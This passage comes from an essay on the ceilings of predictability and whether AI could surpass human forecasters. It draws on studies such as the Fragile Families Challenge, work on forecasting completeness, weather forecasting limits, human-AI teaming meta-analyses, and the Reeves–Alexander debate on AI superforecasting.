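In a real contest, nobody knows the true chances. The organisers know only that about half of the events happened and that the person scored 0.12. If the true chances were 0.99 and 0.01, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.01, and a score of 0.12 would mean the person had closed only 54 percent of the gap. The best score anyone has achieved shows that the ceiling is at least that high, but not how much higher.

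The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can know, as it did for Burgess's parolees. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that researchers can never know whether they have reached the limit, because they can't tell what data they will collect in the future or how powerful algorithms will become. They are right that failed predictions can't prove a ceiling, but a comparison between people and AI usually concerns the information someone could get before the event, and researchers have several ways to narrow down the ceiling for that information.

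### 160 teams with the same data

One way to estimate the ceiling is to give many teams the same data and see whether any of them predicts much better than a simple formula. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published in 2020. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 US families from the birth of a child, around 2000. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams received data from birth to age 9 and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how some teams built their models from theory and earlier research, while others began with many variables.

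For the grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best model had an R² of .19 on children it had not seen, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. This corresponds to a correlation of about .44, which is also what formulas reach for job performance. Accuracy was low for the other five outcomes too. The winning models did only modestly better than a linear formula with four variables chosen by an expert. Similarly, different weights on the same cues usually give similar accuracy.

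The teams may not have hit the ceiling, because they all used data on the same children, and any weakness in that data would have limited all their predictions. Their methods were varied enough that a problem with one kind of model can't explain the result.

### Why the grades were hard to predict

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error in such predictions into two parts. Imagine all the children in the population who share exactly the same answers to every survey question. Their grades still vary, and since no predictor can tell these children apart, this variation is the irreducible error for that survey. A model may also fail to predict the group's true average, which adds what they call learning error:

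expected squared error = variance of outcomes within the group + (prediction − group average)²

If the grades in a group average 3.0 with a variance of 0.50, and a model predicts 2.8, the expected squared error is 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54. Data on more children would help the model get closer to 3.0 but would not reduce the 0.50. Asking more questions could reduce it by splitting the group into smaller groups of more similar children, but the model would then have fewer examples in each group to learn from.

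The contest result doesn't separate the two parts, but there are good reasons to think learning error was large. Even if every question had only two possible answers, 12,942 questions would allow more combinations of answers than there are people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 questions and considered them only singly and in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 weights from 2,121 children. The same questions might therefore support much better predictions with data on millions of families.

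To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done far better or worse than the best model predicted. Some of the explanations were events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella dropped out of school. In other families, the relevant fact was already there by age 9, but nobody had recorded it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. The model predicted average grades of 3.04 for her, and she got 3.75. When the survey asked Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest answer, "not very close", which covered both ordinary cool relationships and ones like hers that included physical fights.

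These stories are plausible, but they can't show how much of the error each kind of cause explains. The families already knew how the children had turned out, and people can usually find a reason for a surprising result afterwards. Other children may have lost a father and kept up their grades. A more telling result is that the interviews did not uncover any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things mattered in each family, which makes them hard for any survey to cover.

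The choice of outcome also made prediction harder. A boy called Charles usually did well at his online school, but in the one term that counted he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. His average over several years would have been closer to the prediction, because temporary ups and downs partly cancel out.

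### From six outcomes to 484

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from seizures to whether the home was dark inside. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and did about as well as the contest winners on the outcomes both had predicted. The median R² was .03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Composite measures, which add up several survey items, were somewhat easier to predict than the rest (median R² of .06 against .02), as one would expect from Charles's case.

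A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of .63), the child's height (.62) and the household's income (.53). Even for these, complicated models seldom added much. For height, a model using only the child's sex had an R² of .33, and adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised it to .62, the same as the best of the thousands of models. Across all the outcomes, the full procedure's median gain over a formula with a single variable was .01.

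So the six outcomes the contest organisers picked were not unusually difficult. But the results also suggest some learning error. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the one-variable formula beat the model the procedure had selected, even though the procedure could have selected that formula. The sample often had too few families for the procedure to reliably identify the best model. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of their sample, keeping the rest for a final check, and they have not tried the newest learning methods.

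Better questions may raise the ceiling more than larger samples do. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a huge government registry, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. New kinds of data may also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays written by British children born in 1958, and its predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment.

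### A simulated Twitter

A simulation can run the same situation repeatedly to show how much the outcome varies, which is impossible with real lives. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) did this for posts on Twitter. They first used real data on 852 million posts from February 2015 to predict how often users would share a post containing a link. The content of a post predicted very little, with an R² below .05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly .2, and adding how widely people had shared that person's earlier posts raised it to .42. On the posts with the most complete data, R² reached .48, but past sharing alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

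The researchers then built an artificial network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection. Each post had a certain contagiousness, and whether it passed from one user to the next was a matter of chance. They released posts with the same contagiousness from the same user 1,000 times and measured how much the results varied. No predictor in this artificial world can remove that variation, even with perfect knowledge of the post and the user, so the ceiling is

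R² = 1 − (average variance between identical runs ÷ total variance)

The ceiling fell from .93 when all posts were equally contagious to .60 when their contagiousness varied by 15 percent around the average. Martin and colleagues suggest that variation produces more of the highly contagious posts, which spread furthest and least predictably. A predictor that had to estimate contagiousness did worse still. In one set of runs, increasing the typical error of the estimate from 20 to 30 percent lowered R² from .8 to below .6.

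They conclude that the realistic limit is close to the .48 they reached with real data, but the simulation gives only weak support for this. That result is 80 percent of what is possible if the ceiling is .60, but only about half if the ceiling is .93. The right ceiling depends on how much posts really differ, which nobody can measure directly. The simulation also treats every decision to share as random. Someone who knew which followers were online and what they cared about could predict some of those decisions, so even .60 is a ceiling only for predictions based on nothing more than the post and its sender.

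All these figures are for predictions made before anyone has seen the post. Predictions that take into account how it spreads in its first hours are generally much better, because posts that start well tend to keep spreading. The ceiling rises as more information comes in, which is one reason forecasters gain so much from updating.

### Completeness

For a few tasks, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

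completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) ÷ (error of the naive rule − irreducible error)

The predictions of the person in the opening example are 81 percent complete. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the irreducible error with a lookup table. In one experiment, 179 students each stated the sure payment they valued as much as each of 50 lotteries. Students disagree, so no rule based only on the prizes and their probabilities can predict every answer. Predicting the average answer for each lottery minimizes squared error, and with nearly 180 answers per lottery, that average is easy to estimate. Burgess's table of parole violations worked the same way.

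| How the valuations are predicted | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery's expected value (naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only about a third of the naive rule's error, but hardly any of the rest can be removed using the same three numbers. To do much better, a researcher would need to know something about the individual student, such as how that student had valued other lotteries.

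The result was very different when people had to write down sequences of heads and tails that looked random. People are bad at this, and their mistakes make the next entry partly predictable. The best existing theory was only 24 percent complete at predicting the eighth entry from the first seven, so a better theory could have predicted far more from the same information.

A model's completeness also depends on the cases it is tested on. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68 percent complete on one set of games and 97 percent complete on another set with one obviously attractive move per game. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several later studies in which economic models were nearly complete, but these too were simple experiments, such as choices between lotteries with two or three outcomes.

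The same ratio gives a rough figure for Goldberg's clinicians. Their judgments accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in diagnoses on average, while the best linear formula using the same test scores accounted for 21 percent. The typical clinician was therefore at most about 37 percent complete, and less if a nonlinear rule could beat the formula.

A lookup table needs many cases that are alike in every recorded respect. It would be useless for the Fragile Families data, where hardly any two families gave the same 12,942 answers, and for elections and wars, each of which happens once. The dispute about human limits is most active in these cases.

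### Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

Weather forecasting has come closest to having both steady progress and a theory of its own limit. Forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, and they can check their predictions every day. Over several decades, better observations, models and computers extended the range of useful forecasts by about one day per decade. Martin and colleagues cite this progress as evidence that useful prediction is possible even in extremely complex systems.

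In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts must eventually stop improving. Small errors in the description of today's weather grow until the forecast is worthless. He thought the smallest errors grow fastest, so each halving of the initial error gains less time than the one before, and the total never exceeds a couple of weeks. If every error instead doubled in two days, each halving would gain two more days, and there would be no fixed limit.

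AI models that learn from past weather now rival conventional physical models, and they have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts from one of these models, GraphCast. With these conditions, its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that followed. The improved starting conditions helped a second AI model much less, which suggests that some of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's faults. The experiment makes a strict two-week limit less certain, but it doesn't refute Lorenz.

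Estimates of the limit for politics deserve much less confidence than a limit derived from physics, because nobody has equations for how a small misjudgment about a government or an army grows over the following weeks. Even the physical limit is open to revision after half a century.

### Whether the best forecasters are near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the ceiling in forecasting political events. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to far surpass people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, as it did in chess. On many others, they believe, irreducible error is high and people have almost reached the limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those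 people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

They don't measure the limit, but some of the Good Judgment Project's results support them. On the project's 0 to 2 scale, superforecasters' error fell from 0.25 in the first week of a question to 0.07 in the last. They were equally skilled in both weeks, so the improvement came mostly from events happening or becoming clear and from less time remaining for surprises. A large part of their early error therefore came from things that were hard or impossible to know at the start, like the death of Bella's father.

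Other results fit the prediction less well. Even superforecasters' probabilities contained some avoidable noise. The prediction also depends heavily on the word "trained", because training alone gave forecasters only a small part of the superforecasters' advantage, so people with only some training are clearly not near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Without a figure for that allowance, they and their critics could disagree about whether a small AI lead had refuted them. The present tie between AI systems and elite forecasters fits their prediction, but it would also fit an AI that was still improving and about to surpass humans.

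Daniel Reeves also expects AI to gain little. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he predicts that AI will become only slightly better than the best people. He adds in a footnote that he means the next couple of years and that this forecast may not hold for a true superintelligence. He argues that most predictions people care about are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. In his example, a game between two top teams is close to a coin flip, and taking home advantage into account improves the prediction a little, while studying the star players adds a tiny bit more. Reeves also co-authored the 2010 study *Prediction Without Markets*, which found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls and very simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues.

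A small difference between two methods is weak evidence of a ceiling, since both may lack the same information. The comparison with markets is stronger evidence than most, because traders can profit from any fact that others have missed. If there were an easy way to predict football much better, somebody would probably have used it to make money, and the prices would have become more accurate.

### Scott Alexander's reply

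Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to Reeves that the markets' advantage of 3 percent in sports and 6 percent for films looks small only because of how the study measures it. In football, a model that used the teams' records made a slightly smaller error than one that used only which team was at home. The market then reduced the error by half as much again. The simple model for films already used the number of screens showing a film and the number of people searching for it online, so it could tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

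Alexander also argues that sports are a bad guide to other subjects, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at the 37 percent of games in which a winning team met a losing one. The market's error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model based on team records and 15.1 for the model based on home advantage alone. Even in these games, the market's error was only about 4 percent smaller than that of the team-record model.

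For politics, Alexander points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier scale, while sports markets beat it by only 0.04. This comparison overstates the professionals' skill, because many political questions ask about unlikely changes, and anyone who bets on the status quo will easily beat 50%. A constant forecast of 20% is a fairer baseline. It would have scored about 0.16 on the questions where the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters scored 0.08. If we take square roots to match the measure in Reeves's study, the superforecasters' error is about 29 percent smaller than the baseline's. A better simple rule, with a different base rate for each kind of question, would narrow this gap, but probably not to 3 or 6 percent. Alexander therefore seems to be right that skill matters more in politics than in football, though these comparisons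 don't show how much more accurate political forecasts could become.

To estimate this, he uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster, who knows every outcome, 100. He makes three guesses about where AI might stop improving, each based on an earlier advance. To illustrate these levels, he estimates the probability each AI would give, on average, to an event that a market put at 50% and that then happened. The last column shows the Brier scores his estimates imply if the AI is well calibrated.

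| Advance that the guess is based on | Highest AI score | Average probability | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a leading team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| From human chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

A small rise in the average, from 50% to 54%, can reflect much larger differences on individual questions. A calibrated AI could achieve it by giving a 64% chance to half of the events that the market considers toss-ups and a 36% chance to the other half. It would then lean the right way on 64% of these questions, which would be very valuable to anyone placing bets.

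The guesses could easily be wrong, as Alexander admits. The first assumes that the next advance will be as large as an earlier one, but advances should get smaller as a field nears its ceiling. The second relies on a score of 50 for Samotsvety, which comes from the team's own account of its record. A reviewer told Alexander that 40 might be more realistic. The team's lead over the professionals would then be 5 points instead of 15, and a further advance of the same size would take AI to 45 instead of 65.

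A deeper problem with Alexander's chess comparison is that chess can only show how far people fall short when everything is in principle knowable, and he and Reeves disagree about whether that is true of politics. A chess player sees the whole board, and no chance event interferes during the game. Alexander reasons that programs can now beat top players even after giving up more than two pawns, so human play must be well short of the best possible, and human forecasting might be too. His estimate of the ceiling is also sensitive to Samotsvety's score, because he puts the room for improvement at three times the team's lead over the professionals. If the team scores 40, the ceiling would be 55 instead of 85.

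The range from 45 to 85 mostly reflects how little anyone knows, and its lower end is close to what Reeves means by "slightly superhuman". Alexander thinks the ceiling may also differ greatly between questions. He suggests that someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough might be able to say with near certainty whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, even if nobody could do the same for a football game. But that person would also have to anticipate decades of laws, wars and business decisions, and the Fragile Families interviews showed that intervening events could make even a six-year forecast wrong.

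Reeves and Alexander disagree more sharply about what a low ceiling would mean. Alexander thinks forecasting is a great test of Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that AI will not leave people far behind in most areas. Reeves thinks it is a poor test, and compares it to predicting that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that luck alone decides, and then concluding that superintelligence is nothing to worry about. He expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, but not at forecasting.

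## What the gap implies about AI more capable than people

Some authors use the evidence of human error to argue that AI could become far more capable than people. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Professionals predict less accurately than simple rules that use the same evidence.
2. The best people predict much more accurately than ordinary professionals.
3. People therefore vary a lot in accuracy, and there is no particular reason to think the best of them have reached the ceiling.
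4. A system with more memory, speed and consistency than any person could predict much better still.
5. Good decisions depend on good predictions, so such a system could also make much better decisions.

Kaj Sotala gives the fullest version of this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Drawing on research on expertise, he argues that experts are good at recognising patterns and at mentally simulating how a situation might develop. People's simulations are small, and Sotala cites Gary Klein's estimate that they involve about three causes and six steps.

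Klein describes a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor followed inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and his predictions were fairly good. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent, but it rose more slowly because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution to the model might have made the next prediction much better. An AI system could track thousands of such factors, investigate several at once, and correct the model after every wrong prediction.

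He also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of useful intelligence fell where human intelligence stops. Human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal, their energy use and the speed of nerve signals, none of which has anything to do with how predictable the world is.

### Accumulating uncertainty

Sotala was partly answering the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016). Lawrence argues that every forecaster has to simplify the world, and that the errors from these simplifications grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Beyond some point, he argues, the uncertainty is so great that more computing power hardly helps.

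Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every month and the forecasts become useless after six months. If the initial error were eight times smaller, it would take three more months to grow as large, so the forecasts would stay useful for nine months. If it were 1,000 times smaller, they would stay useful for only about 16 months. Under these conditions, a forecaster with vastly more knowledge or computing power could forecast only modestly further ahead.

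Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are close to it. He adds that a field's predictability depends partly on the predictor. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theory, so other fields that seem unpredictable now may become predictable too.

Lawrence and Sotala disagree less than this exchange suggests. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that the limit lies far above present human intelligence, although he doesn't expect the results to be unimaginable. Sotala accepts that no AI could make a single plan that covers every contingency, but he thinks an AI could still win by adapting, as a good player does in a game too complex to work out in advance. In the example above, someone who can revise their plan every month may need to predict only a month or two ahead.

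I find Sotala's reply convincing as far as it goes, but his point about coincidence applies to intelligence in general, not to each task. People have already reached the ceiling on some tasks, and it didn't take a coincidence. For example, any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody can predict a fair coin better than chance. So the argument makes it likely that AI could far surpass people on many tasks, but it doesn't establish whether a particular task, such as predicting elections, is one of them.

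### Consistency, data and intelligence

When a formula beats a clinician who has the same eight cues, the clinician has been inconsistent or has weighed the cues badly. A more intelligent clinician would not necessarily have done better. In Goldberg's psychosis study, simple arithmetic on five test scores closed nearly all of the gap between the typical clinician and the best linear formula, although someone first had to find out which five scores to use.

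An AI system would make the same gain over unaided professionals by being consistent, and the gain would be worth having because many professionals still don't use formulas. To do better than people who use a formula, the AI would have to find new cues or better ways of combining the old ones.

The evidence from superforecasters has a similar weakness. Sotala thinks they do well partly because they consider many possible causes, and reasons that an AI that could consider more might do much better. He relies on the unreliable reports of how far ahead superforecasters can forecast. Satopää and colleagues later traced much more of the superforecasters' advantage to lower noise than to better information. This doesn't refute Sotala's explanation, because considering more causes may make forecasts less noisy. But much of the advantage may come from discipline that less gifted people could learn.

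Having a lot of data can also make a system look intelligent. Sotala mentions programs that use people's Facebook "likes" to describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends can. Lawrence makes much the same observation but credits such successes to simple systems with huge amounts of data. If he is right, these successes are evidence that AI can predict better than people without being more intelligent than they are.

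Better evidence for the value of intelligence itself comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed more than 5,000 talented Americans for decades. Among people in the top 1 percent for ability, 3 percent of the highest quarter got tenure at a leading US university, compared with 0.4 percent of the lowest quarter. These universities have few tenured positions, so a slight advantage in ability could make a big difference to who gets one. Patents are less competitive, and 7.5 percent of the highest quarter earned them, compared with 3.8 percent of the lowest. In a group selected as the top 1 in 10,000, the figure was 19 percent. Differences in opportunity or interests may explain some of this. Still, greater ability seems to help even at the top of the human range, at least for invention.

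### Judging ventures and inventing them

In most studies comparing experts with statistical models, a researcher chose the question, the outcome and often the cues, and the expert only had to make the prediction. A parole interviewer, for example, did not have to invent a better alternative to prison. Choosing questions, noticing new cues, planning and inventing are a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and these studies barely test them.

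The same is true of a recent study in which AI did very well. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, took 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked people and about 20 language models which would raise the most. Everyone saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and the researchers registered the predictions before anybody knew the outcomes. The people were 346 managers, who each compared three pairs of projects, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30.

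| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | .74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | .45 | 67% | 50% |
| All the managers combined | .19 | 56% | 85% |
| Ranking at random | 0 | 50% | 19% |

(The last column compares the money raised by each evaluator's five favourites with the money raised by the five projects that did best.)

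With only 30 projects, the difference between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = .063). The comparison also favours AI, because it sets the best of about 20 models against the best of three investors, and the researchers had not selected the investors for a record of accurate predictions. The models' lead over the managers is much clearer.

The study offers some evidence that more capable systems predict better. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning, tended to rank the projects more accurately, and these scores accounted for about a third of the variation between models. Scores on a general knowledge test and a programming test were not clearly related to accuracy, and some highly capable models predicted poorly.

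Every model was judging ideas that someone else had invented. Csaszar and colleagues discuss critics who argue that innovative strategy depends on new theories of how a market could work, and that finding patterns in old data cannot produce such theories. The researchers concede that their task may not test the ability to form them. We would need other evidence to show either that AI lacks this ability or that it will surpass people at it.

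Daniel Reeves expects only small gains in forecasting, but in AGI Friday he describes it as an exception, with chess, mathematics and programming as early signs of what will happen in most fields. Chance plays little part in those three subjects, and people can usually check a solution. If Reeves is right, AI could far exceed people at designing drugs or writing software even if there is a low limit on how accurate political forecasts can be. In that case, even strong evidence that people forecast badly can't establish the broader claim about AI's abilities.

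### People working with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison between people and AI. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people have always become more powerful by using tools, and that it makes little sense to call AI more intelligent than people who can use AI themselves. They make an exception for tasks like chess, where speed matters so much that a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

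This is a reasonable way to think about power, since companies with AI compete with other companies that also have it. As a claim about accuracy, it depends on what counts as using AI. If that includes letting the AI decide alone, people with AI can never be less accurate than AI, but only because the AI's decisions are counted as theirs. A more informative test is whether involving a person makes decisions more accurate than the AI's alone.

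On average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found almost the same pattern for generative AI, such as chatbots, in a nearly separate set of studies. The advantage over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations, which means that the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

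The losses suggest that people often can't tell when the AI is wrong, because if they could, they would improve on it. Bail judges who overruled a risk score often couldn't tell when the score was wrong either.

The new meta-analysis has some unusual weaknesses. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Choosing the better of two performers after seeing the results slightly exaggerates the loss, because the difference between them may be partly due to luck.

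Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association. The finding bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's view of future work, in which people mostly specify tasks and supervise AI systems. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that either the person would approve decisions without scrutiny or less careful competitors would win. The experiments are therefore better evidence against having people give a second opinion on each case than against the division of labour they describe.

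The Kickstarter study shows how a second opinion can reduce accuracy. When the researchers combined the best investor's ranking with the best model's, the correlation with the money raised fell from .74 to .67. For a plain average of two rankings, the expected accuracy is roughly

combined accuracy = (r₁ + r₂) ÷ √(2 + 2r₁₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two accuracies and r₁₂ is the correlation between the rankings. The investors' rankings had correlations of about .2 to .58 with those of the top models. At .58, the formula gives (.74 + .45) ÷ √3.16 = .67, the figure the researchers found. At .2, it gives .77, so an equally inaccurate investor who made different mistakes would have helped.

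With r₁₂ at .58, even the best weights would leave the accuracy at .74, because the model's ranking already contained almost everything useful in the investor's. Csaszar and colleagues call it an "augmentation trap" when a company makes predictions worse by adding human judgment as a final filter. However, they tested only the averaging of finished rankings, not what people can do when they work with a model. A company also wouldn't have known beforehand which model was best. When the models were ranked by accuracy in a second sample of 26 projects, that ranking had a correlation of only about .54 with the ranking from the first sample.

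For political forecasts, the comparison may already be closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor want. Telling the Future reports that the top human forecasters use AI to find information. Wilson reports that Metaculus's professionals had a narrow and statistically insignificant lead over the best bots in the summer of 2026. If those professionals also use AI, their lead is partly a lead for people with AI, and we would learn little from it about how accurate they are on their own.

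### What a small edge is worth

Even if AI becomes only slightly more accurate than people, the difference could be worth a lot. Suppose a prediction market gives many unrelated events a 50% chance, and an AI system picks the right side 53% of the time. If it bets $1 on each event at even odds, its expected gain is 6 cents per bet. After 100 bets, it has about a one in four chance of being behind. After 10,000 bets, its expected profit is $600, and it is almost certain to be ahead.

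Reinvesting the winnings makes the difference much larger. If the AI stakes 5 percent of its money on each bet, it will typically have almost six times what it started with after 1,000 bets. Someone who bets the same way but picks the right side half the time will typically have lost about 70 percent.

Returns are smaller in real markets, because they charge fees and a large bet moves the price. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, made 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi between June and early September 2026. The advantage also disappears if all traders use equally good AI, because prices will then already reflect its forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues expect the same in business, where the advantage would move to companies that have better data or ask better questions.

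More accurate predictions can also bring no benefit, however often someone makes them, if they lead to the same decisions. Imagine a clinic with 10,000 patients, half with a 30 percent risk of a disease and half with a 2 percent risk. Preventive treatment does more good than harm only if the risk is above 10 percent. The clinic's doctor overstates every risk by five percentage points, so she says 35 and 7 percent, while an AI system states the risks exactly. The AI has the better Brier score, but both would treat the same 5,000 patients, so the patients would be no healthier with the AI.

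If the doctor overstated every risk by nine points instead, she would put the low-risk patients at 11 percent, and 5,000 people would get treatment they don't need. A few points of accuracy matter only near a threshold for action, where they matter a great deal. Brier scores and correlations don't account for where that threshold is.

Measures of overall accuracy can also miss performance on the few cases that matter most. The managers in the Kickstarter study ranked most of the projects badly, but their five favourites raised 85 percent as much as the true top five, while the best investor's five favourites raised 50 percent as much. One project raised $481,926, about two fifths of the top five's total, so an evaluator who missed it could not score well. For a fund that looks for rare successes, the managers' ranking was more useful than the investor's, despite its much lower correlation.

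Wars and constitutional changes are different because a government faces few of them and can't rely on good and bad luck to even out. An adviser who is right 53 percent of the time is still better than one who is right 50 percent of the time, but over ten decisions the better adviser will often have the worse record.

### Predicting an event and changing it

A decision-maker usually needs to know what an action would change, and an accurate prediction of what will happen may not help with that. Suppose a hospital has 100 doses of a drug for 200 patients. Half of the patients are so ill that 40 percent of them will die with or without the drug. In the other half, 20 percent will die without it and 10 percent with it. If the hospital estimated every patient's risk of death perfectly and treated those at highest risk, it would give all the doses to the sicker group and save nobody. Giving them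 to the other group would save ten lives.

Records of past patients can be misleading because they already reflect doctors' decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases.

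Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for experiments will limit how fast AI can learn about such effects, because society won't, and shouldn't, let AI run large numbers of experiments on people or economic policy. Sotala is more optimistic, because he thinks an AI could learn a lot about people from the conversations and research already online, and could master subjects such as mathematics and software security with little outside contact.

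Sotala's argument is strongest for those subjects, where an AI can test an idea by itself. It is weaker for medicine and policy, because records show what followed the decisions people made, not what would have followed the alternatives. Some old records contain natural experiments, as when courts randomly assign similar defendants to strict and lenient judges, and a capable AI might find many more of these than researchers have. Where nobody has tried the alternative, someone still has to try it and wait for the result. Even with an excellent analyst, a trial of whether a new drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years.
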